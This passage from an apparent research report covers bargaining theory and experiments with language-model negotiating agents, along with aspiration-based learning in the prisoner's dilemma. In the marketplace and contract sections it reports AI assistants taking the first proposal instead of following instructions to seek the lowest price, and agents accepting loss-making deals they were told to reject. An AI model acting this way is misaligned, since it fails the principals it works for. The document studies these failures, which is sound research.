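- If the talks may collapse at random and leave the buyer with the second supplier, and this risk is the main pressure to settle, the two agents share the remaining 30 equally. The buyer gains 25 and pays 75.
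- If the buyer can leave only by choice, after refusing an offer, the price stays at 80. The buyer already gains 20 by staying, so it wouldn't carry out a threat to leave for 10.
- If the second supplier would sell for 75, leaving is worth 25 to the buyer. The first seller then has to match that gain, and the price falls to 75.

Binmore and colleagues observe that economists who model wage talks often overlook this difference and split whatever remains above the fallback. They also warn that small changes in the rules can matter. In one of Shaked's models, a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as a trader on the telephone might. An ultimatum is then credible in only some equilibria. A software agent that can send a price and close the connection is closer to the telephone trader than to someone haggling in a market.

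An outside option can even hurt the agent that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models buyers who signal a low valuation by responding slowly. If the seller can stop and sell elsewhere, slow responses become a less useful signal. Buyers with high valuations then become less willing to accept at once, and the seller earns less.

### Delay when values are private

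So far each agent has known what the good is worth to the other. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, trace costly disputes to bargainers not knowing each other's values. A buyer with a high value would like to pass for one with a low value, so just claiming a low value convinces nobody. Waiting is more convincing because a high-value buyer loses more by waiting.

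Suppose the seller makes all the offers, there are two rounds, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. With discount factors of 0.9, the seller first asks for about 78.60, then for about 76.90 if the buyer refuses. Only buyers with values above about 93.85 accept at once, while those with values between 76.90 and 93.85 wait for the lower price. The seller gains 9.3 on average. If it could commit to a fixed price of 80, it would gain 10, because no buyer would have a reason to wait.

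No bargaining procedure can remove the problem entirely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two sides aren't certain that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can achieve every worthwhile trade. Their proof assumes that the two sides' private values are independent and that both sides are risk-neutral.

For example, suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. The best possible procedure completes only trades worth more than 10 and captures 84 percent of the potential gains. The two sides can achieve this by naming prices simultaneously and trading at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In the best equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 78 asks for 82 and a buyer with a value of 85 bids 80. They fail to trade and lose a surplus of 7 because each has shaded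 its price.

Ausubel and colleagues note that uncertainty about patience alone doesn't create this obstacle, because the two sides could still trade at some price between their known values. When values are private, though, refusing an offer can be sound strategy, so an extra round isn't always a mistake by the agent.

### A threshold from the cost of waiting, and one from a target

The equilibrium seller also uses a threshold. When both discount factors are 0.9 and the buyer proposes, the seller accepts any price of 78.95 or more, a surplus of at least 18.95, and doesn't look for a better one. A satisficing seller with an aspiration level of 18.95 would respond to every offer in the same way. But if the seller's discount factor fell to 0.4, the equilibrium threshold would drop to a surplus of 2.50, while a fixed aspiration would stay at 18.95.

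The next table shows the outcomes when an aspiration differs from the equilibrium value. In it, a flexible buyer knows the seller's rule and makes the best offer it can, and a fixed agent never accepts or proposes less than its target.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium threshold | Flexible | 18.95 | 21.05 | 78.95 |
| Fixed at 10 | Flexible | 10 | 30 | 70 |
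| Fixed at 25 | Flexible | 25 | 15 | 85 |
| Fixed at 25 | Fixed at 25 | 0 | 0 | No deal |

The modest seller loses almost 9 compared with the equilibrium. It would have accepted more, but the buyer has no reason to offer it.

The stubborn seller gains about 6. If the buyer refuses to pay 85, it faces the same demand next round, when its gain will have shrunk from 15 to 13.5, so it does best to pay at once. A maximising seller can't use this tactic against a buyer who understands its incentives, because the buyer knows the seller would take 24 today over 25 tomorrow. A program with a fixed threshold will refuse the 24 whether or not that is wise, which makes its demand believable.

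If the other side learns a stubborn agent's threshold, it may give in, so the owner of a stubborn agent, unlike the owner of a modest one, wants the threshold to be known.

### Why a principal might send a tougher agent

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would then leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. A buyer can also bind itself by using an agent. If a board authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the agent can't offer more.

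The seller has to know about the limit, or it gives the buyer no advantage. This is a problem for software agents, since the other side usually can't read their instructions and the principal may be able to change them in seconds. Reputation could help. Schelling points out that a party engaged in many negotiations can credibly refuse a concession that would weaken its position in the others. A company that uses the same purchasing agent with thousands of suppliers can do this, provided the suppliers tell each other how their negotiations went.

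A delegate can also hurt the person who sends it. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an experiment in which one side proposed a split and the other could only accept or refuse. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, even though the delegate couldn't serve as a commitment. Responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate the proposer couldn't observe, because proposers expected such delegates to accept lower offers.

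A principal can also change what the agent receives if a negotiation fails. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, finds that the best contract gives the delegate a small share of the deal and a large reward if there is no deal. Suppose a buyer's agent receives 10 percent of the buyer's gain from a deal, or 2.5 if the talks fail. The agent won't accept a deal that gains the buyer less than 25. If the agent and the seller then follow the Nash solution, the buyer gains 32.5 and keeps 29.25 after paying the agent.

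*Agency problems and commitment in delegated bargaining* models a seller who instead pays its agent a commission only above a minimum price. The seller also has to motivate the agent without knowing how capable it is. The best contract gives a less capable agent less discretion and weaker incentives.

### What happens when both principals do it

Suppose each principal chooses, without seeing the other's choice, between a flexible agent and a tough one that insists on 25. Two flexible agents gain about 20 each when rounds are short. A tough agent facing a flexible one gains 25 and leaves the other 15, while two tough agents get nothing. Each principal therefore wants a tough agent only if the other has chosen a flexible one.

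If neither principal can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks the tough agent a quarter of the time. One negotiation in 16 then fails, and each principal gains 18.75 on average, less than if both always sent flexible agents. The outcome is worse when the tough agent has a higher target. If it insists on 35, each principal picks it three quarters of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, more than half the negotiations fail, and the average gain falls to 8.75.

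Jones, in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studied a more general version in which both parties choose their negotiators strategically. In his main case, each party sends a negotiator whose preferences differ from its own, unless the two parties have identical preferences. One side may gain from this, but often both lose.

Schelling had described a similar danger in an example of bargaining by letter. Each party can sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and the sale fails if the demands clash. Letting the parties back down at a cost doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Binmore and colleagues describe a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which the parties don't know this cost when they make their demands. Talks in the model can still end in impasse, and a higher cost may not make that less likely.

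The risk of breakdown can discourage extreme targets. In a model by Rasmusen, being tougher increases a bargainer's share but makes breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share loses more if talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the outcome towards an equal split.

Uncertainty about the surplus also encourages restraint. In a game Nash examined in 1953, both sides name a demand at the same time and receive it only if the surplus covers both. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50. Each principal's best target is about 16.7 if the other chooses the same, and even then their demands exceed the surplus one time in six. If one principal raised its target to 25 while the other stayed at 16.7, the first would average 10.4 instead of 13.9.

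### Telling an agent to be patient

A principal can also make its agent tougher by giving it a patient profile. Suppose a buyer's real discount factor is 0.7 and the seller's is 0.9. If the buyer's agent proposes first, it gains 10.81 when it bargains with the true figure, and 21.05 when it bargains as though the figure were 0.9 and the seller believes this. Since the agents settle in the first round, the buyer never actually has to wait.

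In theory, two principals can both make their agents patient without losing the deal. If both agents bargain with a discount factor of 0.99, they still agree immediately, and the first proposer gains 20.10. A patient agent accepts any offer worth at least its continuation value, whereas an agent with a high fixed target has no room to concede.

The risk is that real agents don't settle at once. If the buyer's patient agent agrees on a gain of 21.05 only in round three, that gain is worth 10.3 to its principal, slightly less than the honest agent would have secured immediately.

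In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested this choice with nine language models. The models took about three rounds on average, compared with the one or two predicted in equilibrium. Each agent's prompt included both discount factors. They set one agent's factor to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, kept the other's at 0.9, and valued the results at the principal's real cost of delay.

When the principal's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their prompt overstated it as 0.9. As buyers, four models did best with the true figure, three with a higher one and two with a lower one. When the real factor was 0.9, every model did best as a seller with the true figure, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower one. The experiment didn't test factors above 0.9, so it couldn't show whether principals with a real factor of 0.9 would have gained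 by exaggerating their patience.

Making the agent look as patient as possible, as the theory implies a principal should, therefore suited most sellers with a real factor of 0.7 but not most buyers. Liang and Xu leave open what happens when both principals choose their agents' patience strategically.

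## Do language-model agents settle for the first acceptable deal?

Faratin and colleagues' bargaining programs had acceptance rules that a designer could read. An agent built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually has no such rule. It gets instructions in ordinary language, reads each message and writes a reply, so researchers have to infer how it decides to stop bargaining from the offers it accepts.

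### First proposals in a simulated marketplace

The clearest sign of early stopping comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a market where each customer and each business had its own agent. A customer's agent could search for businesses, send them messages, fetch replies and pay for a proposal, which listed items and prices. The businesses were fictional contractors and Mexican restaurants, and the larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

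Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase is worth twice the average price of the items if it meets all these requirements, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs $11 on average. She gains $12 if her assistant pays $10 at a restaurant that has both, and loses $9 if it pays $9 at one without outdoor seating. The assistant's instructions are to meet all the requirements at the lowest price. The scoring doesn't penalise waiting, so a maximiser would collect proposals from every business it had contacted before paying.

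The assistants chose the first proposal to arrive 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in the least biased result. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. When assistants favor early proposals this strongly, a business gains more from replying faster than from cutting its price.

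The study also covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and some smaller open models. The newest of these came out in the second half of 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models of late 2026.

A strong preference for the first proposal doesn't by itself show that customers lost money. If all the proposals are equally good, a maximiser can take the first one too. The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether position in search results matters. If the proposals in the timing test were also identical, the assistants lost nothing by accepting the first.

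A separate test gives better evidence of harm. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that longer lists lead assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals then arrive early and get accepted. Unlike most of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every business on its list, but it did no better.

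Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents are "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". In the same discussion, they call the behaviour anchoring and say that some agents never waited to compare. These are different explanations, and the timing test doesn't distinguish between them.

### Longer talks between two agents

Agents that bargain with a single counterpart don't usually take the first offer. In Liang and Xu's experiments, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds and can add messages.

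The main results come from 2,160 of the programme's 9,840 negotiations, in which each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself. Of these, 98.9 percent ended in a deal, after an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with an equilibrium prediction of 1.25. The agents therefore typically turned down about two offers before agreeing.

| Models | Talks that ended in a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | Deals that lost money for one side |
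|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds as a kind of search: stronger models keep making proposals, while weaker ones settle on a rough early offer. Results for individual models support this less well than the averages do. GPT-5.2 took 2.68 rounds, fewer than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which took 3.40 and captured only 84.6 percent of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the quickest at 2.45 rounds and still captured 98.7 percent. When the researchers raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, it settled sooner, with no significant change in the surplus or the split.

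Holding out seemed to bring higher earnings when GPT-5.2 bargained with GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 took 0.43 rounds longer to reach a deal than GPT-5-mini did in that role, and earned an average of 931, compared with 680 for GPT-5-mini.

The agents also settled for good-enough terms, which is different from settling early. Across all nine models, they missed about 4.6 percent of the possible surplus, mostly through deals that benefited both sides but set the wrong quantity. Sellers who opened the talks proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two possible levels of demand. In equilibrium, they would have designed the offer so that the buyer's response revealed the true level.

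*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small experiment. Two agents divided two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods. Splitting both goods evenly captures 75 percent of the possible value. The two Llama models tested captured between 75 and 84 percent when they reached a deal.

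### Deals that lose money

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject a contract with a negative expected profit. The weakest group of models still agreed to one in 19.2 percent of its deals. Most of the agents that stood to lose money were buyers, whose expected profit is harder to calculate. Suppose a buyer faces an average demand of 40 units and can resell each for 60. If it agrees to pay 2,600 for 60 units, it can expect to sell only about 40 of them, for about 2,400, and lose about 200, even though it paid only about 43 a unit.

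Accepting a deal below the reservation value isn't satisficing, because an aspiration level that low would serve no purpose. Liang and Xu say the agent may have miscalculated, failed to check its limit or ignored the instruction, and the contract looks the same in each case. A record of quick acceptances can therefore contain errors that an observer would mistake for modest standards.

Almost all the errors came from two models. GPT-4o-mini made a loss-making deal 36.2 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B did so 20.0 percent of the time. Neither is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reasoning model in the same group, made such deals 2.9 percent of the time. The two error-prone models are also the oldest in the study, so their age could explain part of the difference.

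### Prompted patience and the real cost of delay

Liang and Xu use "strategic patience" for the discount factor in an agent's prompt and "economic patience" for the principal's real cost of delay. The gap between them depends on how long a round takes.

Suppose a buyer loses 10 percent of its gain for each day of delay. If the agents exchange an offer every ten seconds, the buyer's real discount factor is about 0.99999 per round. If a manager takes a day to approve each offer, it is 0.9. The same agent with the same prompt would waste almost nothing in one company and a great deal in the other.

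How bad the slow agreements were depends on how much delay actually reduces the surplus. If it does so as much as the prompts specified, the agents realised 66.2 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4 percent in equilibrium. But a principal whose agents finish in a minute would lose hardly any surplus to delay.

The discount factors in the prompt also changed how soon the agents settled. The talks took 3.39 rounds when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4, and 4.02 when the prompt didn't mention discounting. An agent that held out for a fixed payoff and ignored discounting wouldn't have reacted like this, so a fixed aspiration level is a poor description of these models.

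The prompted discount factors influenced the split more than anything else in Liang and Xu's main design. The design's four variables together explain only about 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share, and the discount factors account for 90 percent of that. The split moved in the direction that theory predicts, but by less than it predicts. In theory, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 should have got about 13 percent of the surplus, but the buyer got 40.2 percent. With the factors reversed, the buyer should have got about 91 percent but got 70.9 percent.

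The model's developer, which wasn't one of the four factors, may account for some of the remaining variation. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40 percent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

### How much agents want a deal

An agreement rate of 98.9 percent suggests that the agents settle readily. According to Liang and Xu, Kirshner and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents were more likely than people to agree, which made their deals more efficient but potentially more unequal.

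The prompt can change this inclination. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents and ran about 120,000 negotiations between those agents. A later version of the study, cited by Liang and Xu, reports 182,812 negotiations. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from their instructions. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, and each was told that it could walk away.

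The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less of the value in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. In the tenancy and job talks, the extra deals outweighed the worse terms, so warm agents earned more points overall. The competition gave credit for agreeing in fewer turns, so the entrants had a reason to write agents that settled quickly.

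A stronger model can close more deals and get better terms. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone. In two of the three parallel markets run only for research, the company randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

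Some employees had asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale after adjusting for those sellers' higher asking prices. This doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' result on dominance, because an effect that shows up across 120,000 negotiations could easily go undetected in a few hundred deals.

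People didn't reliably notice when their agent had done badly. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A principal whose agent accepts too little may therefore not complain, at least until it sees what another agent would have got.

### Anchoring on the opening price

Anchoring is a bias in which an early number pulls later judgements towards it. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, looked for it with AgoraBench, their set of simulated purchases. Three older Gemini models bought a camera from a seller who opened at $550 or $520. In a third condition, the buyer made the first offer. The average prices paid were:

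| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

All three paid more after the higher opening price. Two of them paid least when they moved first, while Gemini 1.5 Flash paid most.

These figures could have causes other than bias. The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it may reasonably infer a higher cost from a higher opening price. A buyer that always starts from the same offer and meets the seller halfway would pay $15 more when the seller opens $30 higher, and the observed differences range from about $5 to $15.

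Oh and colleagues also saw GPT-4o-mini, acting as a buyer, offer $480, lower its offer to $475 and then $450, and return to $480 before agreeing. Neither a fixed threshold nor an ordinary concession curve produces that sequence.

The researchers judged that agents using a standard prompt, which has the model reason before each move, settled too quickly. They also tried a stricter schedule that raised the buyer's offers linearly from 50 to 100 percent of its budget. Against a seller running DeepSeek-v3.2, this closed only 36 percent of single-product deals, compared with 96 percent for the standard prompt, because the seller often walked out.

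A third prompt gave the buyer examples and had it estimate the seller's cost and judge how good a possible deal would be. The buyer again reached a deal in about 96 to 97 percent of negotiations, but its average score on the researchers' measure of buyer performance rose from 1.58 to 1.75. At least some early settling therefore depends on what the prompt leads the model to work out.

### Why the two results can both be true

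Agents take the first proposal in a marketplace but turn down about two offers before settling with a single counterpart. These findings are compatible, because the number of rounds in a two-party negotiation mostly shows how demanding an agent is, while the marketplace shows whether it keeps looking after it has found something acceptable.

The same stopping rule can produce long talks or an immediate purchase, depending on the setting. In the trade example, if a lone seller opens at 100 and comes down by 5 each round, a buyer that wants a gain of 15 refuses three offers and accepts 85. If three sellers send prices of 84, 78 and 70, in that order, the buyer accepts 84 at once.

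The settings also differ in how an agent gets another offer. In alternating-offer talks, it refuses by making a counter-offer, and the protocol then has the other side reply. In the marketplace, it has to delay paying and check its messages again without knowing what it will find. Even a capable bargainer could fail to do this.

Two results from the marketplace suggest that assistants fail to wait for other offers rather than satisfice. When assistants saw the names of three identical businesses in one list, the leading models chose each about equally often, so they had no general preference for whatever came first. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result and did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that paid the first suitable business would be unlikely to beat a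 random choice unless the search or the order of replies favoured cheap businesses.

If the assistants were satisficing, they were going against their instructions, because their principals had asked for the lowest suitable price and had never said what would be good enough. This differs from a principal choosing a modest target, since nobody chose the standard the assistants applied or knows what it is.

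### An experiment to separate the explanations

Existing studies mostly change one factor at a time or several together, so to separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the order of the offers, their quality and the stated target independently. For example, a buyer's agent could receive prices of 90, 80 and 70, in all six orders, for an item worth 100 to the buyer. In some runs the prices would arrive one by one, and in others in a single message. The instructions would ask for a gain of at least 15, a gain of at least 25, or the lowest price.

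Suppose the prices arrive one by one as 80, 90 and 70. A satisficer with a target of 15 buys at 80, while one with a target of 25 rejects 80 and 90 and buys at 70. An agent that accepts whatever offer it has will buy at 80 with either target.

In a second comparison, the agent receives all three prices together and is told to find the lowest. An agent that overpaid before only because it didn't wait for later offers now buys at 70, while one that stops reading at the first tolerable price still pays 80.

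Anchoring needs a separate test, with an opening price that the agent can't accept. The agent, acting as buyer, could first see an offer of 105 or 140 from a seller who then leaves the market, followed by an offer of 88 from a second seller. If the agent accepts 88 more often after seeing 140 than after seeing 105, the opening price has changed its judgement. Experimenters should tell the agent that the two sellers' costs are unrelated, or it could reasonably treat the first price as information about the second seller.

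The agent should also know how many offers are coming and that none will expire. Otherwise, a maximiser might accept the first one to avoid losing it. After each offer, the experimenter could ask the agent to name its current favourite, as Caplin, Dean and Martin did with people. The question might itself prompt the agent to compare offers, so the experimenter should ask it in only some of the runs.

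The same models should then bargain with a single seller. Only one of the nine models in Liang and Xu's main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also in the marketplace study, so the apparent conflict could come partly from comparing different models.

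## What do agents with aspiration levels learn when they meet repeatedly?

Two agents that deal with each other repeatedly can learn from their own results. The simplest rule based on an aspiration level is to repeat an action if its payoff met that level and to change it otherwise. An agent can follow this keep-or-change rule without knowing the other agent's payoffs, or even that another agent exists. Aspiration-based Q-learning, by contrast, requires the agent to estimate each action's payoff.

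Researchers have mostly studied the rule in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

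### Keep or change in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players have a fixed aspiration of 2. If both cooperate, both get 3 and keep cooperating. If both defect, both get 1 and switch to cooperating. If only one defects, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch to cooperating. Whatever their first moves, both cooperate from the third round on at the latest.

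Other aspirations lead to different results:

| Aspiration of both players | Start: both cooperate | Start: one defects | Start: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Cooperate forever | Defect forever | Defect forever |
| Between 1 and 3 | Cooperate forever | Cooperate from round 3 | Cooperate from round 2 |
| Between 3 and 5 | Never settle | Never settle | Never settle |

Players who aspire to a payoff below 1 are content with mutual defection, and one lapse is enough to end their cooperation for good. Players who aspire to more than 3 are dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation, so they end up alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, with an average payoff of 2.

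With an aspiration of 2, a player that defects once gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so it gains nothing by defecting, even though the other player isn't trying to punish it. If the lone defector got 6 instead of 5, an occasional defection would leave it better off.

The rule does badly against a player that always defects. An agent with an aspiration of 2 gets 1 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. Both payoffs are below its aspiration, so it keeps switching between the two actions and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 3.

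The agent can escape if its aspiration falls with experience. A common formula is

α(t + 1) = λ · α(t) + (1 − λ) · r(t),

where α is the aspiration, r is the latest payoff and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A higher λ makes the aspiration change more slowly. If λ is 0.9 and the agent starts by cooperating with an aspiration of 2, its aspiration drops below 1 after 11 rounds. It then defects, finds a payoff of 1 good enough, and keeps defecting. The constant defector now gets only 1 per round.

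### Aspirations that match experience

An aspiration of 2 works well here, but the players had no reason to choose it. A player who gets 1 or 3 every round would probably come to expect that payoff instead. In *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) therefore looked for aspirations that equal the average payoffs they lead to in the long run.

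In their model, each player has a probability of choosing each action. A payoff above the aspiration makes the player more likely to repeat the action, and a payoff below it makes the player less likely to. They assume that:

- a player's new probabilities depend continuously on its old ones and on its aspiration
- if an action with probability p beats the aspiration, its probability rises to at least p^k, for some k between 0 and 1
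- after a disappointing payoff, the player gives every other action some chance
- an action that gained from one disappointment keeps some chance even if the player then succeeds with something else
- one or two bad rounds can't rule out an action that had at least an average probability

A learning rule that Bush and Mosteller proposed in 1955 meets all these conditions.

Their first main theorem covers players who have fixed aspirations and never make mistakes. It assumes that no payoff exactly equals an aspiration, that at least one outcome gives both players more than they aspire to, and that neither player has an action that always satisfies that player and always disappoints the other. Under these conditions, play eventually settles on an outcome that satisfies both. From any position, the players have at least a fixed positive chance of reaching such an outcome within about four rounds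 and repeating it forever, so with unlimited rounds they eventually do. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both aspirations are between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both.

Bendor and colleagues add "trembles", rare moments when a player forgets what it has learned and starts again with random probabilities. For given aspirations and any positive rate of trembles, the process has a single long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where the players began. An equilibrium with consistent aspirations is the limit of these patterns as trembles become rare, provided that aspirations equal average payoffs in each pattern.

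They prove that, in a symmetric game, such an equilibrium exists at any Pareto-efficient outcome that gives both players the same payoff, provided some other outcome is worse for both. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual cooperation meets these conditions. With a slightly weaker definition of equilibrium, the theorem extends to any efficient pair of actions that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself.

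Mutual defection is also an equilibrium under the weaker definition. If both players aspire to 1, a single lapse ends cooperation, because the defector is satisfied with 5 and keeps defecting, while the other player gets 0 and starts defecting too. They return to cooperation only if both try it in the same round, since a player that tries alone gets 0 and goes back to defecting.

The players' aspiration level makes a large difference when mistakes are rare. Suppose players use the simple keep-or-change rule and choose the wrong action 1 percent of the time. They both cooperate in about 96 percent of rounds if both aspire to 3, but in only about 0.5 percent if both aspire to 1. In both cases, the players earn roughly what they aspire to, so they have little reason to revise their aspirations.

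The players cooperate because their actions affect each other's payoffs, not because they are unable to find the best action. Bendor and colleagues note that a player with consistent aspirations, learning alone in an environment that doesn't change or involve chance, always ends up with the highest possible payoff. With two players, each one's change of action alters what the other earns, and this feedback stops either from keeping the gain from defecting.

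### Aspirations that move during play

Bendor and colleagues kept aspirations fixed while the players learned. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) let aspirations change with experience and occasionally shift at random. In their model, a player switches action only after a payoff below its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. They prove that if aspirations adapt slowly enough and the random shifts are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. Mutual defection can last when aspirations are fixed at 1, but not under these conditions.

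A small shift in one player's aspiration can end mutual defection. As a simplified example, suppose a disappointed player always switches actions. A and B both defect and aspire to 1, λ is 0.9, and A's aspiration rises by chance to 1.2.

1. Both defect and get 1. This is now too little for A, which switches.
2. A cooperates alone and gets 0, so it goes back to defecting. B gets 5, and its aspiration rises to 1.4.
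3. Both defect and get 1, which is too little for either of them. Both switch.
4. Both cooperate, get 3 and carry on.

B's brief success raised its aspiration, so mutual defection no longer satisfied it. Cooperation recovers from the same kind of shift. If both players are cooperating with aspirations of 3 and A's rises to 3.2, A defects several times, but by round 16 both are cooperating permanently.

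The aspirations have to move slowly for this to work. Suppose both players are cooperating with aspirations of 3 and A defects once by mistake. If λ is 0.9, cooperation returns after two rounds. If λ is 0.2, B's payoff of 0 lowers its aspiration so much that B is satisfied with the 1 it gets from mutual defection, while A's aspiration has risen so much that A is dissatisfied with the same payoff. A then cooperates alone and B exploits it, and then the roles reverse. The players repeat this cycle forever and average 1.75 each per round.

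Slow adaptation can also help a player get a larger share. Napel (2002) studied a similar rule in a small version of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. Play became efficient in the long run, and the rule didn't favour any particular division. But in his simulations, players did better if they were slow to lower their aspirations and slow to change their actions when disappointed.

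### New partners every round

The feedback between two players disappears if they don't meet again. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Palomino and Vega-Redondo, 1999) models a large population whose members get a new partner every period. Everyone shares one aspiration, which follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff. If the players respond strongly enough to disappointment, a constant share of them, always less than half, cooperates in the long run.

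The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 explain why cooperation is limited to half the population. When the aspiration is between 1 and 3, only players whose partner defected are disappointed. Those who cooperated got 0 and switch to defecting, while those who defected got 1 and switch to cooperating. If both groups switched at the same rate, the population would settle at half cooperators. But getting 0 is more disappointing than getting 1, so cooperators are more likely to switch. If the chance of switching is proportional to the shortfall and the aspiration equals the average payoff, about 31 percent cooperate.

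A defector in this population doesn't suffer from the change it causes in its victim, because the victim's next partner is usually someone else. Results about pairs therefore apply best to a few agents that keep meeting, such as the main suppliers in a small market.

### Stochastic collusion

The sociologists Flache and Macy (2002) studied a version with more gradual learning, in which players come to cooperate through what they call "stochastic collusion". The players' behavior varies randomly until they happen to cooperate several times in a row, and each success makes the next more likely. Flache and Macy found this in two well-known learning models, including Bush and Mosteller's.

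Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, rebuilt a version of the Bush–Mosteller model that Macy and Flache had used. Each player has a probability p of taking the action it has just chosen. It measures its satisfaction, s, as the payoff minus the aspiration, divided by the largest such difference in the game, ignoring signs. So s is always between −1 and 1. The player then updates p, using a learning rate l between 0 and 1:

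- if s is positive, p rises by (1 − p) · l · s
- if s is negative, p falls by p · l · |s|

In Macy and Flache's main example, the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and both players aspire to 2. Suppose each cooperates with probability 0.5 and l is 0.5. If both cooperate, s is 0.5 and each player's probability of cooperating rises to 0.625. If one defects and the other cooperates, both probabilities fall to 0.25, because the defector learns to defect more and the cooperator learns to cooperate less.

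On average, these changes pull each player's probability of cooperating towards 0.37, where the effects of satisfaction and disappointment balance out. At that point, both players cooperate in only about 13 percent of rounds. But a long enough run of mutual cooperation brings their probabilities so close to 1 that they may never defect again. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that two players who start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, with l at 0.5, have a 44 percent chance of cooperating forever from the first round.

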